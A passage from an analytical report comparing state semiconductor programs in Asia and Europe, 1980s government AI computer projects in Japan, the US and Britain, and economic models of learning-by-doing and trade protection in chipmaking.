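Japanese chipmakers got most of their money from banks. Many belonged to a keiretsu, a group of affiliated companies with its own large bank, and Bown and Wang write that this credit let them keep expanding during downturns, when American rivals had to cut back. Miller gives more weight to manufacturing quality, citing one study in which Japanese chipmakers averaged a tenth as many defects as a big American firm. He considers the joint VLSI research project far less important than either credit or quality. Three of the world's ten largest chip companies by revenue were Japanese in 1980, and five were in 1990.

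Cheap loans encouraged Japanese firms to build too much capacity for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and Korean firms then undercut them. American companies that had lost the DRAM business, most notably Intel, had moved into more profitable microprocessors. The same credit that helped Japan catch up probably also helped to keep its firms in a commodity business.

### Korea: a state institute and three conglomerates

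South Korea's income per head was $459, about the same as Guatemala's, when its government named semiconductors a strategic industry in the late 1970s. Unlike most poor countries, South Korea had a few large private companies able to take on big projects. Three of these conglomerates, or chaebol, went into chips: Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai.

The Korean state's main instrument was the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). It did some basic research itself, coordinated work inside the companies, and pressed the chaebol to move from assembly into products that needed more design and earned more. Through the 1980s the government paid for most of Korea's semiconductor research.

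Goldberg and colleagues retell the clearest example of how this worked, which involved telephone exchanges rather than chips. Korea's communications ministry wanted a domestic electronic exchange, a project too risky for any private firm. The ministry used its position as the buyer of the country's telephone equipment to persuade foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to hand over some of their technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed an exchange suited to a country with a large rural population. Private firms joined at the research stage and did all the manufacturing.

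The chaebol got their chip technology mostly from American companies. They formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and each chaebol bought companies in the United States to get their engineers. Micron, an American memory maker, licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s, and in 1992 it asked the US government to impose duties on Samsung's chips. Japanese firms had expected Korean firms to become competitors and shared much less technology with them.

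Trade policy also helped Korea. In 1986, under threat of American tariffs, Japan agreed to raise its chip prices, which let Korean newcomers undercut Japanese companies. Samsung and Hyundai had subsidized credit as well. By 2000 both were among the world's ten largest chip companies. In little more than a decade, Korea had benefited from a state laboratory, American licenses, cheap loans and a trade dispute between its two main competitors, and the histories do not make it possible to separate their effects.

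### Taiwan: a license, a pilot plant and two companies

Taiwan had no large firm like Samsung. Its electronics firms were mostly small subcontractors that assembled products for Western companies, so the state took on the early risk. In 1973 the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). A year later Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), drew up a plan for ITRI to license American chip technology and run a factory. Some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers objected that the government should create good conditions for innovation and stay out of manufacturing, as Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) records, but Sun's side won.

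In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2012), Robert Tsao, who later ran one of the resulting companies, said that Taiwan considered 14 suppliers. It chose RCA because RCA was the most advanced in CMOS, a type of chip that uses little power. He called the project technology transfer rather than research, because the plant was meant to prove that Taiwan could mass-produce chips at a profit before private firms took over. The contract ran for ten years and covered design, wafer fabrication, packaging, testing and production management. ISDP (2025), a Swedish policy institute, dates it to 1976.

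The deal cost about $10 million, and its most valuable part was probably the training. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance* describes how one group of ITRI engineers studied chip design at RCA in New Jersey while others learned process improvement in Ohio, quality control in California and equipment management in Florida. They opened the pilot plant in 1977, and within six months 70% of its chips worked, compared with 50% in RCA's own factories. RCA's process drew lines 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) wide, which was good enough for electronic watches, but advanced computers then needed 3 microns.

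In 1980 ITRI turned the plant into a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and gave it the equipment, the instructions and key engineers. By 1985 UMC was Taiwan's most profitable company. Miller nevertheless calls the RCA project's results disappointing. Both can be true if he was judging the project against the world frontier, which no Taiwanese company had yet come close to.

TSMC came out of a second ITRI program, meant to develop more advanced chips. Morris Chang, who had spent more than 20 years at Texas Instruments before becoming ITRI's president, doubted that Taiwanese designs could compete, so he proposed manufacturing other companies' designs. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, contributed money and its manufacturing process, and ITRI supplied the workforce. Local businessmen invested too, though Miller reports that the government had to push them. The state paid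 for much of TSMC and arranged the rest of the funding, but the idea that made the company valuable came from an executive who knew the American market.

ITRI recruited about 400 university graduates a year by letting them work there for at least four years instead of doing ordinary military service. Unusually, it aimed to lose 15% of its staff annually, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40% of managers in the nearby Hsinchu Science Park, where most of the industry had settled, had worked at ITRI.

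The companies eventually turned against ITRI. When it began a program for more advanced chips in 1990, UMC's chairman complained that subsidized spin-offs would compete unfairly, although UMC was itself a subsidized spin-off. Asterisk reports that the economics ministry canceled ITRI's guaranteed annual budget in 1993. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* reports that the legislature halved the budget in 1994 because critics thought the money was going to mature firms that no longer needed it.

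### China before 2014: joint ventures without leverage

China opened a semiconductor research institute in 1960, staffed partly by people who had trained at American universities, and made its first integrated circuit a few years later. From the 1980s its policy relied on joint ventures, businesses co-owned by foreign and Chinese companies. *Re-Innovation Nation* (Minnich 2022) lists the main steps. In 1989 the government set out to create five "backbone" chip companies, four of which were or became joint ventures. Project 908 followed in 1990 and Project 909 in 1995, again with foreign partners who were supposed to share their technology. Officials were disappointed with the results, and in 2000 they opened the industry to investors of every kind.

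Some of this produced factories, but much less know-how, because in many high-profile deals the foreign partner employed large numbers of Chinese workers while keeping the critical expertise among its own specialists. Even years after 2014, China had only about 7% of world chip fabrication, none of it at the frontier, according to figures cited by Goldberg and colleagues.

Minnich's explanation is bargaining power. In other industries, China made foreign firms hand over technology in return for access to its market. Between 1995 and 2015 it introduced 29 ownership restrictions on foreign investment in civilian aircraft manufacturing and 24 in car production, but none in semiconductors. Cars that foreign companies made in China were mostly sold there, so Beijing could threaten to shut those companies out. But most chips that entered China went into products for export. Foreign companies needed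 China as a customer less than China needed them for jobs and access to buyers overseas. A bank analyst in Taiwan and an academic at a Chinese university both told Minnich that the government had to offer good terms to attract investment.

Minnich argues that a large market gives a country little leverage if most of what it buys is imported for processing and re-export, a narrower claim than the common one that China's home market was too small. Comparing many industries, he found that strategic industries that depended least on processing for export were more than twice as likely to face technology transfer rules as those that depended most. But he counted only formal rules, and he found that informal pressure to share technology was pervasive in chips. He can explain why China wrote no transfer rules for the chip industry, but he does not directly show that such rules would have brought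 it to the frontier.

Minnich's later *Divide and Conquer* (2026) argues that a country's ability to trade market access for technology depends on the number of foreign firms and the gaps between them, as well as on the country itself, because weaker competitors have more reason to accept such a deal. That would help explain why Taiwan, with a tiny home market, could choose among 14 suppliers.

Miller puts more of the blame on the Chinese state. He relies on Douglas Fuller, a scholar of the industry, who found that chip companies with heavy government involvement struggled to improve while a few private firms with strong foreign connections did better. SMIC, China's leading foundry, made its best progress in the 2000s, when it ran much like a private company and hired engineers who had worked in foreign fabs to train local staff. American export rules were also meant to keep China at least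 two generations behind. Weak leverage, clumsy ownership and foreign restrictions all acted at the same time, and one country's history isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Europe: joint programs and what they left

European governments began with tariffs, national champions and efforts to attract American fabs. Miller argues that these policies left each country with firms that were too small and too focused on domestic buyers. He counts Britain's Inmos, a state-backed chipmaker of the late 1970s, among the failures.

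In the 1980s governments tried cooperation. Siemens and Philips started the Mega project in 1984, with money from the German and Dutch governments, to catch up with Japan in memory chips. Siemens was to produce a DRAM that stored 4 million bits, and Philips a faster kind of memory chip that stored 1 million. Siemens had to license the preceding generation of DRAM from Toshiba to keep to its schedule, and Philips gave up its part of the memory business in 1990. The Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), which ran from 1989 to 1996, brought in more countries, equipment makers and chip users to develop chips with features well below a micron.

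Its successor, MEDEA, was also funded jointly by governments and industry. The National Academies noted in 2003 that MEDEA's officials had reported closer cooperation among European companies and a rise in industry employment. The officials had an interest in reporting success, and employment rose in many places during the 1990s boom.

Europe looks weaker in company rankings, though they don't show a collapse. Philips was the world's fourth-largest chip company in 1980 and the tenth-largest in 1990. STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian company, was sixth in 2000 and eighth in 2010. No European company made the top ten in 2020. Infineon, a Siemens spin-off, was one of the four firms that dominated memory chips in the early 2000s.

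Europe's two best-known successes developed largely outside these plans. Arm, a British company founded in 1990 without government involvement, licenses the processor designs used in nearly every mobile phone. ASML, which Philips spun off in 1984, makes the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. Miller says EUREKA, the European research scheme that included JESSI, played almost no role in ASML's success, though he credits the Netherlands' educated workforce and research facilities.

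### Which factors separate the cases

Singapore is a useful comparison with Taiwan because its government helped found Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the year TSMC opened, to do the same kind of contract manufacturing. Chartered lost money for years, and after its sale in 2009 it became part of GlobalFoundries.

| Case | Foreign technology | Demanding customer | Private money at risk | Skilled engineers | State stepped back | Result |
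|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950s–60s | Little | Defense and space agencies | Yes, beside public research money | Yes | Yes, by about 1970 | World leader |
| Japan, 1950s–80s | American licenses | Computer makers abroad | Yes, with cheap bank loans | Yes | Gradually | Led in memory, then declined |
| South Korea, 1970s–90s | Alliances, licenses, American acquisitions | Computer makers abroad | Yes, with subsidized credit | Yes | Gradually | Leader in memory |
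| Taiwan, 1970s–90s | RCA, then Philips | Foreign chip designers | Little at first | Yes, many trained at RCA | Yes, in the 1990s | Leading foundry |
| Singapore (Chartered) | Foreign plants nearby | Chip designers | Unclear | Yes | Company sold in 2009 | Years of losses |
| China before 2014 | Joint ventures, know-how often withheld | Few | Little in state firms | Few with modern fab experience | No | Far behind the frontier |
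| Europe, 1970s–90s | Some licenses and American plants | Mostly home buyers | Yes, with subsidies | Yes | Partly | Smaller share, strong niches |

Nearly every row, including the disappointing ones, involves foreign technology, so its presence can't explain why some programs did better than others. How it was transferred may matter more. RCA trained Taiwanese engineers in its own factories, and the Korean chaebol bought companies together with their staff. In many Chinese joint ventures, the experts stayed with the foreign partner.

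Every successful program invested in training, as Miller says, but training alone was not enough. Europe had excellent engineers, and Singapore had a well-trained workforce. China had researchers with degrees from Berkeley and MIT as early as the 1950s, but it lacked people who had run a modern production line, and SMIC did best when it hired some.

Whether private money was at risk does not separate the successes from the failures either. Taiwan succeeded although its state carried nearly all the early risk, while Siemens and Philips put their own money into the less successful Mega project. Cheap credit went both to Japanese firms that later overbuilt and to the Korean firms that overtook them. Asterisk makes a better argument, that the kind of state help matters, because a company can pocket a cash subsidy without improving, but blueprints for a fab are worth nothing until it builds one.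 That fits Taiwan, though Taiwan's firms also received cheap loans and tax breaks.

In most of these histories, the state withdrew too late for its withdrawal to have caused the industry's success. Taiwanese companies demanded it once they could do without ITRI's research. In the United States, federal purchases shrank as a share of the market because commercial demand grew rapidly. SMIC's progress stalled as the Chinese government took a larger role in managing it, which is some evidence that withdrawal helps, but officials may also step in when a company is already in trouble.

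Having demanding customers comes closest to distinguishing the programs that succeeded from those that failed. American chipmakers had to satisfy missile engineers, and the Asian leaders had to satisfy computer companies that could buy elsewhere. Europe's champions sold mainly to their home markets. Japan and Korea protected their home markets, but their firms still had to compete for sales abroad. Chartered also had to win customers in an open market, however, and it failed. Firms sell abroad partly because they are already good, so the table may overstate how much selling abroad contributed to their success.

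The failure of Singapore's Chartered suggests that two sensible programs could not both have produced a firm like TSMC, because foundry profits went mostly to the largest firm. None of the five factors captures this. Miller admits that it is hard to identify why Singapore did worse than Taiwan.

### Does every industry need foreign technology?

Goldberg and colleagues say they found no domestic semiconductor industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology. The cases in the table support this claim. Japan bought licenses, while Korea and Taiwan used licenses, training and acquisitions. Even Siemens, an old and capable engineering company, turned to Toshiba for technology.

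The claim is weaker than it sounds because hardly any country could contradict it. Americans invented the transistor and the integrated circuit, so every later entrant was bound to use American ideas in some form. Testing the claim would require a country that had money and good engineers and tried to build an industry in isolation. China in the 1960s is the nearest example in these histories. It made an integrated circuit within a few years and then fell behind, but political upheaval and a closed state economy could also explain why it fell behind.

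The American exception isn't absolute either. Slomovic credits the idea behind the integrated circuit to G. W. A. Dummer, a British radar engineer who described it in 1952, and two of Fairchild's eight founders were born abroad. The exception mostly holds, though, because these foreign contributions were ideas and people rather than licensed factories.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. Firms that caught up quickly had help from foreign companies that were willing to teach them, and no amount of subsidy has yet been shown to substitute for that help. This doesn't mean that such help guarantees success.

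### Few cases, and most of them allies

Five factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so seven cases leave at least 25 combinations without an example. Researchers also chose most of these countries because they succeeded. Goldberg and colleagues mention Israel as a successful but smaller producer, and few histories cover countries that tried and gave up.

Taiwan's industrial policy was less successful in biotechnology than in semiconductors. In 1982 the government made biotechnology a priority on the advice of the same panel of foreign and overseas Chinese experts that guided its electronics policy. Thirty years later, the National Academies found it far from clear that the modest results had been worth the large investment. A study of chips alone would not show that officials who were capable and well advised in one industry could still do poorly in another.

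All three Asian successes took place during the Cold War, in countries allied with the United States. Minnich argues that Washington often encouraged American firms to license technology to Japan, Korea and Taiwan, so these governments never had to offer access to their markets in exchange. Companies also had commercial reasons, as Micron did when it licensed technology to Samsung. Alliance with the United States can't fully explain the successes, since West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were also allies and their state programs did worse. But no country has caught up in chips as a rival of the United States, so we can't tell from these histories whether the Asian methods would have worked without American goodwill.

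## State programs to build AI computers in the 1980s

Japan, the United States and Britain each announced a large public program for AI in 1982 or 1983. Japan and the United States also paid for specialized computers to run it, so their programs are the nearest precedents for the public AI computers that governments buy today. At the time, most AI researchers tried to write human knowledge down as symbols and rules and let a computer draw conclusions from them. They called a program that imitated a specialist in this way an expert system. Ordinary computers were much better at arithmetic than at handling symbols, so many researchers concluded that AI needed its own hardware.

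### Japan's Fifth Generation project

MITI, the ministry that had controlled Japan's technology licenses, began planning a new kind of computer in 1979. Its committees met more than a hundred times and chose a machine whose basic operation would be a logical inference rather than a calculation. For example, from the rule that every fab needs clean water and the fact that a certain building is a fab, the machine could infer in one step that the building needs clean water. Programmers would write such rules and facts in a logic programming language, and engineers would design the hardware to suit that language. The planners wanted a prototype that would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, using a thousand processors working in parallel on parts of the same problem.

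Koichi Furukawa, a researcher on the project, gave these targets in an overview that an American official in Tokyo passed on in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). Furukawa put the cost at about 54 billion yen over eleven years, all of it from MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to about $417 million. Foreign observers had expected Japan to spend much more. A 1989 Los Angeles Times article, *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*, recalled a multibillion-dollar plan for a machine that would think, talk and obey voice commands.

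Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to run its Fifth Generation computer project. ICOT first built workstations for its own researchers, then several models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. It intended the machines for software that reasons with large bodies of knowledge, and tested them on legal cases, protein sequences and chip design. ICOT reported that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. This was an achievement in parallel computing, but the figure doesn't show whether each processor was fast, because it compares the machine only with itself.

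Furukawa estimated that each processor made roughly 200,000 inferences a second. At full efficiency, the 512-processor machine could therefore reach about 100 million, the bottom of the target range. In a two-year follow-on project, ICOT wrote software that translated its programs into C, a common programming language, so they could run on ordinary computers. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), the translated programs ran at 2 million inferences a second on one commercial workstation and 3.7 million on another. The test programs may have differed, but a single commercial processor seems to have been roughly ten or more times as fast as one of ICOT's.

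ICOT needed the follow-on project because all its major software, including the operating system, ran only on its own machines, which few people outside the project had. A committee that MITI convened to assess the results rated them highly as academic work, but judged them too far from what the market needed for computer companies to sell within a few years. ICOT's budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in fiscal 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993, and the research center was due to close in March 1995.

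Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics have judged the project by the wrong standard, because MITI's aim was basic research for the benefit of the whole world and it never intended to make Japanese industry more competitive. Furukawa also wrote that the planners wanted to move from catching up to contributing to science. Both accounts date from after the commercial disappointment, but they match the published technical goals better than they match newspaper reports of a talking machine. Even by this standard, though, the research was of limited use to the world because other scientists could not run it on their own computers.

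### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the program to Congress partly as an answer to Japan. The fullest account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its funding before the two historians had finished, so they had inside access without having to please the agency. They never found an accounting of the program's cost, but a later freedom-of-information request produced ledgers that add up to just over $1 billion.

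The program aimed for "machine intelligence", meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, wanted to pay for chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what became possible. Cooper thought Congress would fund only products, so the plan promised a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and battle-planning software for the Navy.

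DARPA bought LISP machines and helped to invent other kinds of AI computer. A LISP machine was a workstation whose circuits suited LISP, the language most American AI researchers used. DARPA had earlier funded its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two start-ups, Symbolics and LMI, were selling versions. In 1984 DARPA ordered 30 machines from Symbolics for $2.76 million, or about $92,000 each after a discount of roughly 35%. It bought about 100 LISP machines in all and lent them to its researchers.

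DARPA also funded new parallel computers and planned to spend about $85 million on them in fiscal years 1985 to 1987. The best known was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed as a student at MIT to store and search large networks of facts. It had about 65,000 very simple processors, each with its own small memory. His company, Thinking Machines, finished the first full-size version ahead of schedule in 1985.

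DARPA's projects had uneven results. The agency canceled the land vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though researchers kept improving self-driving test vehicles. The Navy got two working planning systems, and the speech recognition work met or exceeded its goals. By the early 1990s, officials had stopped talking about machine intelligence and moved the effort into a government-wide program for fast scientific computing, and Congress never asked what had happened to the original promises.

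### Britain's Alvey program

Britain also responded to Japan, but it did not center its program on a national computer. According to a minister's statement in Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, the government set up the Alvey committee in 1982 at the request of the information technology industry, which was worried about foreign competition. The resulting program paid companies and universities to do "pre-competitive" research together, meaning research that stops short of a product. Its main fields included knowledge-based systems, software engineering and advanced chips, and its public funders were the trade and defense ministries and the science research council (Hansard, 1988).

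Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, puts the budget of Britain's Alvey Programme at £350 million over five years. He asks why a government that opposed picking winners and was committed to competition had picked a few technologies and paid rivals to cooperate. The program was due to end in June 1988, and the government did not replace it with a similar one. That April, according to Hansard, the MP Jeremy Bray complained that relying on the European research program ESPRIT II instead had left a void in support for applying new techniques. Bray was in opposition, but the minister's reply also pointed to ESPRIT.

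### How ordinary computers overtook the special ones

DARPA's purchases show the process most clearly, because its researchers could choose their equipment and Roland and Shiman recorded the prices. In the early 1980s, most AI researchers shared large computers that could not address enough memory to run LISP well. For a few years, a LISP machine was the only computer on an individual's desk that solved this problem.

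Only AI researchers wanted LISP machines. The manufacturers sold too few to spread their design costs or make them cheaply, so prices stayed between $50,000 and $100,000. Companies such as Sun were selling general-purpose workstations to engineers of every kind, using processors that improved quickly because so many customers were paying for them. By early 1986, these workstations could run LISP programs as well as other software. A LISP machine still cost three to four times as much, even with DARPA's discount.

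A special-purpose computer can lose its lead before its maker is able to replace it. Suppose it begins four times as fast as an ordinary computer at its chosen task, and ordinary processors double in speed every two years. The ordinary computer catches up after four years. If weak sales mean that the maker needs five years to produce a new model, its customers will already have left. Furukawa reported that the speed of ICOT's sequential processors quadrupled every three years, but commercial processors still passed them.

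DARPA's researchers switched almost at once from LISP machines to Sun workstations. The agency bought 23 of the workstations in February 1986 and had 45 on order by June. Among the makers of LISP machines, LMI failed in 1987, Xerox and Texas Instruments stopped making them, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

DARPA's software efforts were also falling short. The agency had hoped for a general expert system that could take in the rules of any field, but its contractors could not combine the necessary kinds of reasoning in one program. In the late 1980s the head of its computing office, Jack Schwartz, was unwilling to put more money into expert systems that showed so little promise. Glickman notes in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* that speech recognition instead advanced by borrowing statistical methods from outside traditional AI, and that these became practical on personal computers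 in the 1990s as ordinary processors and memory improved. Cheap general-purpose chips therefore ran first the older AI software and then the statistical methods that succeeded it.

The Connection Machine lasted longer because customers found another use for it. Its first version had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the kind scientists use, partly because DARPA did not want to alarm supercomputer makers. Scientists nevertheless began using it to simulate fluid flow. Thinking Machines had sold about 150 machines by 1994, at least 24 of them to DARPA, before it stopped making hardware.

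### What the programs left behind

The programs' defenders point to people, tools and ideas that outlasted the machines. Uchida counted about 30 researchers who moved from the Japanese project to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993, many of them with doctorates based on their project work. This is a useful but not a large contribution, since about 600 people were working on the project at ICOT and in companies in 1991. Nobody compared these researchers with similar engineers outside the project, some of whom must also have become professors.

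ICOT also gave its software away. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files, and dozens of universities were teaching with the translated version. The number of copies is weak evidence of how much people used the software. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims that the project "proved" its technologies for building large knowledge-processing systems, but this claim is even weaker evidence because ICOT chose the tests and ran them on its own machines.

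In the United States, the best-documented benefit came from MOSIS, a service that combined many researchers' chip designs on one wafer so that each paid only a small part of the manufacturing cost. DARPA had started MOSIS before Strategic Computing and then paid for it through that program. Hillis used it for an early Connection Machine chip. In 1986 university research and teaching accounted for 89% of MOSIS's use and commercial customers for 1.5%. These figures help to explain why a private competitor had already closed, but they don't measure how many of the students would have learned chip design without MOSIS.

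The common version of LISP that DARPA supported also outlasted the LISP machines. Competing laboratories had been writing incompatible versions, and the agency required a shared one on every LISP machine it bought. Because no manufacturer owned the standard, it remained useful when researchers moved to other computers.

The evidence that parallel computing succeeded technically is stronger than the evidence that it needed state support. DARPA funding brought several designs from the laboratory to the market, and Intel and Carnegie Mellon University put the main parts of one of them on a single chip. But Kahn and his colleagues believed that conventional supercomputers were approaching physical limits, and a few companies were already selling parallel machines, so the industry would probably have moved to parallel computing anyway. Roland and Shiman also report a view that DARPA's support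 hurt Thinking Machines by protecting it from the market for too long.

Strategic Computing deserves little credit for the internet, although DARPA had built the internet's predecessor. Barry Leiner, who ran DARPA's networking research, already had enough money and feared the attention the new program would attract, so he kept his work out of it. By the time networking joined the program in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in the field. The workstations DARPA bought did increase demand for local networks, but nobody has measured by how much.

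The largest claim for Strategic Computing is that one piece of logistics software, used in the 1991 Gulf War, repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the program. Roland and Shiman repeat this as something people say and give no calculation, so it should count as an assertion. Britain at least commissioned outside assessments of its Alvey program. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) examined value for money before the program had finished, and the government paid for a full study, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy and others, 1991).

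### The cost of choosing a design early

Japan made the firmest early choice. Its planners settled on logic programming before the project began, and the hardware, operating system and applications all depended on that decision. When the logic language Prolog proved unsuitable for parallel work, ICOT's researchers designed a replacement, but they could change course only within logic programming. They did not get their software running on other people's computers until after the main project had ended.

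DARPA made a similar mistake with LISP machines and recovered within about two years. It bought finished products in batches and let researchers pick from several manufacturers, so it could stop buying when their preferences changed. It spent a little over $15 million on equipment from 1984 to 1992, a small part of the $1 billion. An official choosing one machine for everybody in 1984 would have had good reason to pick the Symbolics model, and would have been stuck with it when researchers' preferences changed.

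Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, avoided backing a single design. He had studied ILLIAC IV, an earlier DARPA supercomputer that combined many untested parts. Its cost rose from $8 million to $31 million, and it reached about a twentieth of its intended speed. Squires funded many projects at different stages and gave more money to those that worked. Several failed, including a large machine called Monarch that went far over budget, but none stopped the program. Spreading the money did not produce machine intelligence, however, because better hardware could not make expert systems work.

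Officials, private investors and companies all misjudged the hardware. Private investors backed Symbolics and LMI, and Xerox and Texas Instruments spent their own money on LISP machines. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's purchases, said that the agency had simply bought what researchers asked for. Roland and Shiman reply that an agency proud of its foresight should have seen further than its researchers. That criticism is fair, but the companies whose survival depended on judging the hardware correctly did no better.

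The 1980s programs cannot show whether specialized AI hardware will always lose to mass-market processors. Glickman writes that until recently the US government paid for most American AI research, because companies saw little profit in work that took so long to pay off. The specialized machines therefore had few buyers, while the processors that beat them had a mass market. If AI had been a mass market, the specialized chips could have had the advantage of high sales.

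The results of these programs also can't distinguish a bad choice of design from bad timing. Kahn thought that intelligent software would need about a thousand times more computing power than was available in 1983. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. If so, a government that had chosen the right hardware would still have failed to get the AI it wanted.

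## Economic models of learning, subsidies and protection

Economic models can remove one policy and calculate how the industry would have developed without it, which the country histories could not do. Most of these models start from learning by doing, the fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows.

### The learning curve

Chips get cheaper to make with experience mostly because fewer of them fail. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that a factory may throw away 90% of its output early in a chip's life and less than 10% later. Running the factory costs about the same either way, so each working chip becomes much cheaper. Economists describe the fall with a formula:

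unit cost now = starting unit cost × (cumulative output now ÷ cumulative output at the start)^(−b)

Costs fall faster when b is larger. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, equals 1 − 2^(−b). Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22% for foundries, which makes b about 0.36. Each doubling then cuts unit cost to 78% of its previous level, and three doublings cut it to about 47% of its starting level (0.78³).

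A hypothetical firm has made 100,000 wafers and plans to make 100,000 more this year. That will double its cumulative output and cut its unit cost to 78% of the starting level. If a subsidy persuades it to make 150,000 instead, its cumulative output will reach 250,000 and its unit cost will fall to about 72%. The firm can then underbid its rivals, win more orders and gain more experience. Governments hope that a temporary subsidy will start this cycle and leave a lasting lead.

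The lead fades if the extra orders don't come. If the firm goes back to making 100,000 wafers the following year, its unit cost falls to about 64% of the starting level, compared with 67% without the subsidy. Its advantage has then shrunk from 6 points to less than 4. Volume alone may not be enough to lower costs, either. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that the gains come from deliberate work to raise yields, and that firms lose some of the knowledge when they move a process to another site.

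A steep learning curve doesn't by itself justify a subsidy. A firm that keeps everything it learns already has a reason to produce more early on, and firms appear to act on it. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that wafer prices in Taiwan would typically have been about 9% higher if its foundries had ignored how current output lowers future costs. The case for public money is stronger if other firms also benefit from what one firm learns, or if learning concentrates production in so few places that a disruption would be dangerous.

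### Did protection create Japan's exporters?

Japan first became a large exporter of chips with the 16K memory chip, which stored about 16,000 bits and was at its peak around 1980. American firms complained that Japan's big electronics companies, which both made and bought chips, were buying from one another and shutting out foreign suppliers. In *Market Access and International Competition*, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) tested whether a closed home market could explain Japan's exports.

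Baldwin and Krugman estimated that American firms supplied 88% of the 16K memory chips sold in the United States but only 13% of those sold in Japan. In the rest of the world, the American share was 72%. Chips cost little to ship, so distance could not explain the low share in Japan. These shares are rough, because they had figures only for integrated circuits as a whole and assumed that each region bought memory chips in the same pattern.

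In Baldwin and Krugman's model, each firm decides at the start how much capacity to build and keeps it running for the life of the chip. The firm's yield rises with experience, so output grows and prices fall. The model simplifies the industry to six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. Baldwin and Krugman inferred costs from prices by assuming that no firm made a profit, and found that American firms would have had costs about 6% lower than Japanese firms at the same output. The model reproduced the actual market shares only with a barrier around Japan equal to a 26% tariff.

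Baldwin and Krugman then removed the barrier from their model. Without a protected home market, Japanese firms would sell fewer chips, which would raise their unit costs and reduce their sales further, so none of them finds it worthwhile to enter. A seventh American firm enters instead, and the average price falls from $1.47 to $1.37 in Japan and $1.30 in the United States. In the model, protection therefore created Japan's exporters but left the country's total benefit from the chip, counting both buyers and producers, about 5% smaller than under free trade.

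The loss to Japan depends partly on Baldwin and Krugman's assumption that profits in the actual industry were zero, which left Japanese producers with no gains to offset the higher prices that Japanese buyers paid. The assumption was reasonable for an industry with nine sizable competitors, but it ruled out any result in which higher profits made up for those prices.

Baldwin and Krugman had other doubts about their model. Learning gives large producers such an advantage that, under the usual assumptions about competition, the model could support only about two firms. They had to assume that firms competed much less aggressively, which they called "disturbing". They also treated competition in each generation of memory chip as separate, and described this as their "key untrue assumption". If making 16K chips helped Japanese firms dominate the next generation, the 64K chip, the model left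 out a benefit to Japan. It also left out any benefit to the rest of the economy from having a chip industry.

Baldwin and Krugman based the learning rate in their simulation on a widely repeated claim that chip costs fall by 28% with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study that simply compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975. Baldwin and Krugman used 0.28 as the exponent b, which gives a fall of about 18% per doubling rather than 28%. The lower rate happens to be close to what later research found.

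### Who learns from whom

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipment data from 32 firms for seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's share of sales, using a standard model in which firms with larger shares have lower costs. They then estimated how much of the fall in a firm's costs came from its own past output, from other firms in its country and from firms abroad.

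Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip another firm made, and it learned as much from foreign firms' chips as from those of other domestic firms. Japanese firms learned no faster than others. Because the rest of the industry usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, a firm still gained more experience in total from others' output than from its own. A country that subsidizes its chipmakers therefore also helps foreign rivals lower their costs.

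Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Each generation lasted three to five years, so any lead a subsidy bought would probably be short. This partly supports Baldwin and Krugman's decision to treat each generation as a separate competition, though the estimate for the step from 16K to 64K chips was fairly large and too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

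Studies of other chips reached different conclusions about how long a lead can last. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that experience carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that users can erase and reprogram. Goldberg and colleagues found some carry-over in foundries. Even for DRAM, the size of the learning effect is not settled. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found less learning after accounting for firms selling several products at once.

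| Study | Chips | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Learning from other firms | Carry-over between a firm's products |
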